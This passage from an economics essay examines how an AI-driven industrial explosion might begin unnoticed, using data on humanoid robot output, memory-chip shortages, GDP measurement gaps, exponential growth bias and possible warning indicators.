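Technologies with long formative phases also tend to spread slowly afterwards. Some of this pattern comes from the definition, because a slow S-curve takes longer to reach both 10 and 90 per cent of its final level. The definition also works only in hindsight. Nobody can say whether humanoid robots have left their formative phase without knowing how many robots people will eventually build.

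The nuclear power example in this table is a warning against scaling up too early. Builders moved to large reactors after only 41 units, and Bento connects this with the rising cost of French reactors. The first fully automated mines and chemical plants would also be large and complicated, and their owners would be tempted to skip small trials too.

*Drivers of Technology Diffusion Speed in Countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, which fits S-curves to 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies. The median technology takes 27.5 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling in a country, which implies an early doubling time of 4.3 years. Newer technologies spread faster, with the typical time falling from 44 years for those that first came to market in 1743 to 7 years for those from 2011. Small, cheap, simple and short-lived products also spread faster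 than large, complex ones.

How fast a technology spreads depends surprisingly little on the country. How well a state functions explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in speed. Technologies spread somewhat faster in democracies on average, but this doesn't hold consistently for individual technologies. Greene and colleagues tried combining national and technical characteristics, but no combination explained more than 32 per cent of the variation.

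Among technologies adopted mainly by firms, size, use of materials and lifetime had no clear link with speed, so the advantage of small, short-lived products may not apply to factories and other capital goods. The records also leave out technologies that never reached the market, so they probably make success look faster and easier than it is.

### Robots in 2026

The number of factory robots has grown steadily but not explosively. Companies installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. China installed 59 per cent of them. The total in use rose 9 per cent to 5 million, a rate that would double it every eight years. The IFR forecasts continued growth rather than a take-off, with annual installations reaching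 806,000 in 2029.

Manufacturing workers still greatly outnumber these robots. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), the world has 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and even South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has 1,066, or about one for every nine employees.

Humanoid robot production is growing much faster from a tiny base, but estimates of its size vary widely. For 2025, People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives 13,000, Denain and Rivière give 16,000, and Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* gives more than 20,000. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and over 30,000, the last for Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body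 put China's total above 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

Makers of humanoid robots differ in which machines they count. Unitree, which counts only robots with two legs, had built about 18,000 humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Its rival AgiBot, whose range includes models on wheels, had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

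Following one firm's counts over time is safer. The research company Counterpoint counted shipments of 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), over 16,000 in the third quarter. At that pace, shipments double about every eight months. Denain and Rivière had estimated a doubling time of six months up to 2025 and expected it to lengthen to roughly nine months by the end of 2027.

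Only 12.8 per cent of these robots, about 2,800, went into manufacturing in the first half of 2026, while a third went into entertainment and 27 per cent into research and data collection, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Factories probably installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months. Counterpoint described factory and warehouse projects as still at the trial stage in the third quarter. Current growth therefore shows how fast companies can build humanoids, but does not yet show that manufacturers want them.

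### How many humanoids by 2030?

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could build if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that this happens at the end of 2027 and that people still run the factories. They mostly leave out robots building other robots.

The first method takes the recent annual growth of each type of robot and speeds it up by as much as past emergencies sped up production growth. In the most comparable emergencies, the factor by which output multiplied each year was 1.4 to 2.2 times its earlier value. For humanoids, this gives annual production of 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

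The method is crude. Output of robot arms now grows by about 9 per cent a year, and the same adjustment would raise this growth to between 50 and 140 per cent. Growth in wartime factories did accelerate that sharply, but governments at the time could order car makers to stop making cars.

The second method is to find the part that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so the supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three or more times as many.

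Reducers, unlike chips, don't need clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think reducer production could rise 10- to 30-fold in an emergency. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant takes less than a year. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

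These figures are far above market forecasts. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). The two estimates are compatible, because only Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in what robots can do. Politics could also split the supply chain, since in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and their parts.

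A shortage of workers wouldn't limit production at this stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, which looks low. One American robot factory plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that density the total would be nearly 800,000. But the IFR's figures imply about 330 million manufacturing workers worldwide, so even 800,000 would be only a quarter of a per cent of them. Robot makers could easily hire that many people from the rest of industry. Building the mines and power stations for an economy that doubled every year would take far more workers.

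### The memory-chip shortage

Demand for computer memory is currently growing faster than factories can expand. AI data centres need enormous amounts of DRAM, the main type of working memory. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers earned 369 per cent more than a year earlier but shipped only about 4 per cent more, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. The price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026).

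So very high prices produced hardly any extra memory within a year and mostly changed who got it. Manufacturers gave priority to the high-bandwidth memory that AI systems use, which takes up more factory capacity than ordinary DRAM. Makers of phones and laptops had to pay more or use less. An autonomous sector would face the same limit in its first years.

Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, when new plants should open, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. At that rate, capacity would take about three and a half years to double, despite some of the strongest demand the industry has ever seen. Memory makers may be building more cautiously than they could because past booms have ended in gluts. Some now ask customers to pay 25 to 30 per cent of an order in advance or to share the cost of a new factory.

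Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doesn't expect supply to catch up before late 2028, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). The finance chief of SK Hynix, one of the three largest memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. The research firm TrendForce predicts that prices will stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, partly because high prices have already reduced demand for consumer electronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026). If TrendForce is right, some of the new plants will open while prices are falling.

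## Why the early phase is hard to notice

Several of the industries in the last section doubled every year or two while the economies around them grew at their usual pace. The first years of an industrial explosion could look similar in economic statistics. A small sector barely affects total output, national accounts miss some of what a new kind of industry produces, and people greatly underestimate how large something will become if it keeps doubling.

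### A sector too small to see

Take the fast sector in a slow economy from the first section, with starting sizes F (fast) and S (slow) and growth rates b and a. If p is the fast sector's share of total output, the ratio of fast output to slow output is p/(1 − p), and it grows at the rate b − a:

p/(1 − p) = (F/S) · e^((b − a)t)

Solving for the share gives

p = 1/(1 + (S/F) · e^(−(b − a)t))

The fast-growing sector's share of total output, p, follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent. If the sector grows at rate b and everything else grows at rate a, total output grows at the rate a + p(b − a), so the sector raises total growth only in proportion to its share.

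Suppose the sector starts with a millionth of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Its initial output is a little over $100 million a year, about the sales of one medium-sized factory.

| Years from the start | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| 10.4 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 13.9 | 1% | 3.5% |
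| 16.4 | 5% | 5.6% |
| 17.5 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 19.2 | 25% | 17% |
| 20.8 | 50% | 36% |

The sector takes almost 14 years to reach 1 per cent of output. By then it is adding about 0.7 percentage points to the growth rate, but growth over the past year is only half a point higher because the sector was half the size a year earlier. From 1 per cent, it takes under four years to reach 10 per cent and under seven to reach half of all output.

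Half a percentage point is well within the normal variation of GDP growth. American growth was 2.6 per cent in 2019, about −2 per cent in 2020 and about 6 per cent in 2021. Economists can also disagree by more than half a point about a single year. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted in The Nightly from The Economist, put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at 2.7 per cent after a large downward revision to the job figures, and credited AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*.

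Suppose that growth normally varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and that a careful economist announces a change only when growth is 3 points above normal. In the example, total growth reaches that threshold, 6 per cent, after 16.6 years and passes 30 per cent less than four years later. Averaging over several years, the usual way to remove noise, doesn't help much because the sector quadruples in two years.

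The quiet phase is shorter if the rest of the economy supplies the sector. In the seeding model from the section on the transition, total output is 6 per cent higher after one year if the sector receives 13 per cent of GDP. But people would notice that much money going into robot factories even without GDP statistics.

Watching the small sector directly would give an earlier warning. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may exist in small quantities long before it affects total growth, and he looked for examples from before the Industrial Revolution. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. The world economy took about a century to double at that time, but by the twentieth century it was also doubling about every 15 years.

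Hanson treats this match as weak evidence. Other measures of science grew at different rates, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He also points out that many things grow faster than the economy and that nearly all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. In 1750, nobody could have known that journals would be more important than any other fast-growing novelty.

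### What national accounts leave out

AI computing is a current example of very fast growth that hardly appears in GDP. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how much AI computing American data centres do. It starts from their electricity use, calculates how many hours each type of chip could run on that electricity, and multiplies those hours by rental prices.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
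|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips) | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| AI's contribution to GDP, by their own definition | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |

Capacity grew by more than 200 per cent a year, doubling about every seven months. Yet overall economic growth stayed moderate, and productivity statistics barely moved.

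Most AI services are intermediate goods, which businesses buy to make something else. GDP counts only final products, to avoid counting the same work twice. If a law firm pays for an AI system, the payment is one of its costs, and GDP includes only what its clients pay. This hides the size of the AI industry but not all of its effects. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) points out that if better AI let the firm handle more cases with the same staff, the firm's productivity would rise.

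Statisticians record AI activity under many categories, including cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. An autonomous sector would be split up in the same way, with its robots under machinery, its chips under electronics and its factories under construction. Statisticians would have to add up the pieces to see that they formed one fast-growing system.

Price adjustment is the hardest problem. To measure real output, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Korinek and McKelvey find that the price of AI answers of a given quality falls by about 94 per cent a year, even after allowing for longer answers. By the standards of official price indexes, falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year are exceptional. Adjusted with Korinek and McKelvey's price index, American AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year.

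That figure depends on treating higher benchmark scores as more valuable output, a link that Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge is uncertain. They also had to assume that companies split their computing about equally between developing AI and running it. If all the gains in quality had passed into final products, real American GDP growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They regard this as an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement of AI currently has a large effect on GDP.

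AI's small share of the economy does more to hide the early phase than gaps in official statistics do. By one definition, AI's contribution to GDP rose by about $148 billion in 2025, or half a per cent of American GDP. Even if official statistics had captured all of it, the effect would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

Korinek and McKelvey expect that growth in capacity could suddenly start to appear in GDP. AI prices fall quickly now because each system competes with slightly older ones. Once AI can replace workers, buyers may compare its price with wages instead, so the price could stop falling and would no longer offset the growth in capacity.

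Physical production should be easier to track, because statisticians can count tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours without judging their quality. They would still have to judge the quality of robots, as they do with AI systems, because a new model might work twice as fast as last year's.

### A boom made of imports

Building data centres has also added surprisingly little to American GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). About 1.3 per cent of GDP is spending above the earlier trend. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimated that GDP would have been only about 0.3 per cent lower without this extra spending.

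The early phase is hard to notice mainly because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. An imported server counts as investment, but the national accounts subtract the same amount as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP. The boom's rise in share prices has also encouraged people to spend more. Together, the extra investment and this consumer spending have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

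*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a very different calculation that Furman had made a year earlier. He found that without investment in information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. This exaggerates the boom's effect, making it look responsible for nearly all growth, because the calculation removes the investment but not the imports that supplied it. It also ignores what else the money and workers might have produced. In the year to late 2026, construction spending on factories fell by 22 per cent after adjusting for costs, while data centres boomed.

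Imports hide the boom only in the GDP of the country that buys the equipment, because world product includes the chips wherever companies make them. But extra spending of 1.3 per cent of American GDP is only about a third of a per cent of world product.

### Why people expect too little

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 in five years, multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and asked what it would be five years later. At that rate, it would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that.

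In such experiments, people continue a series that grows at rate g as if it grew at βg, where β is typically below 0.2, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Someone with a β of 0.2 who sees a quantity double every year would expect it to double over the next five years, when it would actually grow 32-fold. In the same study, showing people more of the series didn't improve their guesses.

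In Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors when growth was inverted into a shrinking series than when they saw a growing one. When the series consisted of numbers, about a quarter of them estimated it correctly. A robot maker's growth might therefore be easier to understand if it is shown as a falling number of workers per robot.

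A low guess isn't always a mistake, though. The participants saw only five numbers, with no explanation of why the growth should continue. It was sensible to expect the government to act long before pollution rose another 150-fold.

Evidence from household finances is harder to explain away, because the interest on a loan doesn't slow down by itself. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year, the interest rate looks like 20 per cent but is about 35 per cent, because the borrower has the full $1,000 for only the first month. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that the American households that most underestimated such rates also borrowed more and saved less, after accounting for many other differences. Levy and Tasoff (2015), summarising the results in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these households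 also had lower net worth.

Experts who can do the arithmetic also underestimate fast growth. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, which implied growth of about 12 per cent a year. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. For years, the IEA's main scenarios showed annual installations levelling off soon, but they kept rising.

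The IEA replies that its scenarios show the results of existing or announced policies and aren't forecasts. Its analysts understood compound growth, but they wrongly assumed that solar power's rapid growth would end when the subsidies of the time did. The same assumption would have worked well for nuclear power, whose capacity in 2000 was roughly a tenth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency had expected in 1974. So the early phase is hard to notice partly for psychological reasons and partly because nobody has a reliable way to tell which fast-growing industries will keep growing.

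### Possible warning signs

Other statistics could move before GDP does. The lead times below are rough guesses, because nobody has ever observed an industrial explosion.

| Sign | How long before GDP it might move | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | Little or no lead, but figures come out quickly | Weather, electric cars, data centres |
| Machine-tool orders | Six months to two years | Recovery from a slump, an arms build-up |
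| Prices of scarce parts | One to three years | Ordinary shortages, hoarding |
| Robot doubling times | Several years | Subsidies, fashion, sales to researchers |
| Capital goods made without labour | Several years, less the delay in publishing data | Higher profit margins |
| Long-term interest rates | Up to ten years, if investors foresee the change | Government borrowing, inflation, an investment boom |

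Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* gives reasons besides delay not to wait for GDP growth to accelerate. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. For example, an AI system that cost $10,000 an hour to run would be too expensive to transform the economy but could still help a government or company gain power. Rival countries might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them.

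Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, but the growth of world product became striking only around 1850. A commenter under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a forum copy of the essay, replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700, citing population growth of 0.18 per cent a year, twice the previous rate. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world product. The example is therefore weak evidence, but the general point also applies to factories, because investors choose where to build and governments decide what to allow before any of the output appears in GDP.

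### Nordhaus's tests and their update

In a paper formally published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an "economic singularity" is approaching, by which he means growth of more than 20 per cent a year driven by information technology. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adapts three of these tests and adds others. Each month it rates every indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of a transformation.

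| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | Unclear | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
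| Productivity is rising outside information technology | No | Not tracked |

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six tests as failures, although Nordhaus calls one of those results ambiguous. Nordhaus extended the trends for the two tests that passed to see when growth would reach 20 per cent. In his example economy, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80 per cent around 2100.

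Straight-line projections of this kind can be badly wrong when a share follows an S-curve. In the example at the start of this section, the fast sector's share is 1 per cent after 14 years and is rising by 0.66 points a year. A straight line from there reaches 50 per cent after another 75 years, but the sector gets there in seven. So although Nordhaus's projection is good evidence that the singularity was not close in 2017, it is only weak evidence that the singularity is a century away.

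In July 2026, the Stanford lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. It sees no decisive evidence. The lab rates an indicator as mild if its latest value is in the top fifth of the range predicted from its behaviour before 2020, and as strong if it is in the top twentieth. By chance, two or three of the twelve would be rated at least mild, so six is more than expected.

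That is less impressive than it sounds, because several of the indicators measure similar things and tend to move together. The method also compares each indicator's current value with its trend level in 2010, so a trend that continued unchanged after 2010 can count as evidence. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had been rising long before modern AI.

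Electricity generation was rated mild because its growth had picked up slightly. In an industrial explosion, growth would rise much more. Electricity output in Binder's model doubles in about four years, which means it grows about 19 per cent a year, faster than a run of hot summers could make it grow.

### What interest rates could reveal

Interest rates are an appealing sign of faster growth because they reflect what investors expect as well as what has already happened. As in Hanson's model of investment, savers want a return equal to their impatience plus the growth they expect in consumption per head. If impatience is 1 per cent and people expect growth of 2 per cent, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is 3 per cent.

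If investors became certain that growth would jump to 30 per cent in five years, the rate on a ten-year loan would rise to 17 per cent in one model. If they saw only a one-in-ten chance of this, the rate in the same model would be 3.8 per cent, less than a point above normal. Interest rates would therefore give a clear signal only after most investors were convinced.

Economists disagree about which way real interest rates would move. Nordhaus expects them to fall towards zero as capital becomes abundant, while the Stanford lab expects them to rise. A rise fits an industrial explosion better, because a machine that can produce another machine in a year earns a very high return. In July 2026 the lab raised its rating for real interest rates to mild, from neutral in an earlier edition of the tracker. But Furman's simulation suggests a more ordinary explanation for at least part of any rise.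 Data-centre spending adds to demand in an economy already at full employment, so the Federal Reserve raises rates to restrain inflation.

### Orders, robots and labour in the supply chain

An automated economy would need far more machinery than today's, so companies would have to order machine tools long before total output grew. Japan's machine-tool makers publish their orders within weeks of the end of each month. But orders for capital goods swing widely. Japanese machine-tool orders fell by about two-thirds in 2009 and more than doubled in 2010, when the world was only recovering from a financial crisis. A doubling from a record high would be a more convincing sign of explosive growth.

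Prices can rise before factories have time to expand. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI had raised the prices of memory chips and other products enough to increase overall inflation. AI's effects on productivity and jobs were still small. High prices show that demand exceeds supply, but not whether the buyers are building something that can sustain itself.

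Robot numbers measure the process more directly. If humanoid shipments kept doubling every eight months, as they did in 2026, they would match annual installations of ordinary factory robots in a little over two years. That would mean much more if most buyers were factories, but so far most are not.

The most direct sign would be a fall in the labour needed to make capital goods, because full automation requires it to reach zero. The Stanford lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to workers and how much to the owners of capital, across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 for the owners of its capital and spends $50 on parts. If the $50 is split equally between wages and capital further down the chain, capital receives another $25, which brings its share to $45, or 45 per cent. A share of 100 per cent would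 mean that no one in the chain was paid wages, so machines could make more machines without human labour.

Capital's share of costs showed no sign of an industrial explosion in mid-2026. In electronics it was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its earlier peak.

The measure could still give a false alarm, because it includes profits. If the robot maker simply raised its price to $120, capital's share would rise to 54 per cent with no new automation. Counting the hours of human work that go into each robot would avoid this problem, but factories and their suppliers would have to report hours by product, which they rarely do now.

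### What a two-year delay costs

When capacity doubles every year, a country or company that starts two years before another has four times the capacity. If both keep doubling, the ratio stays at four, but the absolute gap doubles every year. The later starter could catch up by buying machines from the leader or by growing faster. But if both competed for the same copper, sunny land or other scarce resource, and each took it in proportion to its size, the leader would get 80 per cent.

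Governments would face a similar problem even without a rival. In this section's example, a careful economist notices the change in GDP when the fast sector makes up 6 per cent of output. If parliament then took three years to pass a law and put it into effect, the sector would make up 31 per cent by then. It would also have many more owners, employees and customers with a reason to oppose the law.

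Acting on every early sign would also waste resources, since most fast-growing industries slow down without transforming anything. Improving measurement would take fewer resources, but it takes time. Korinek and McKelvey note that national accountants took decades to start counting research as investment after they first proposed it. By comparison, a sector that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years.
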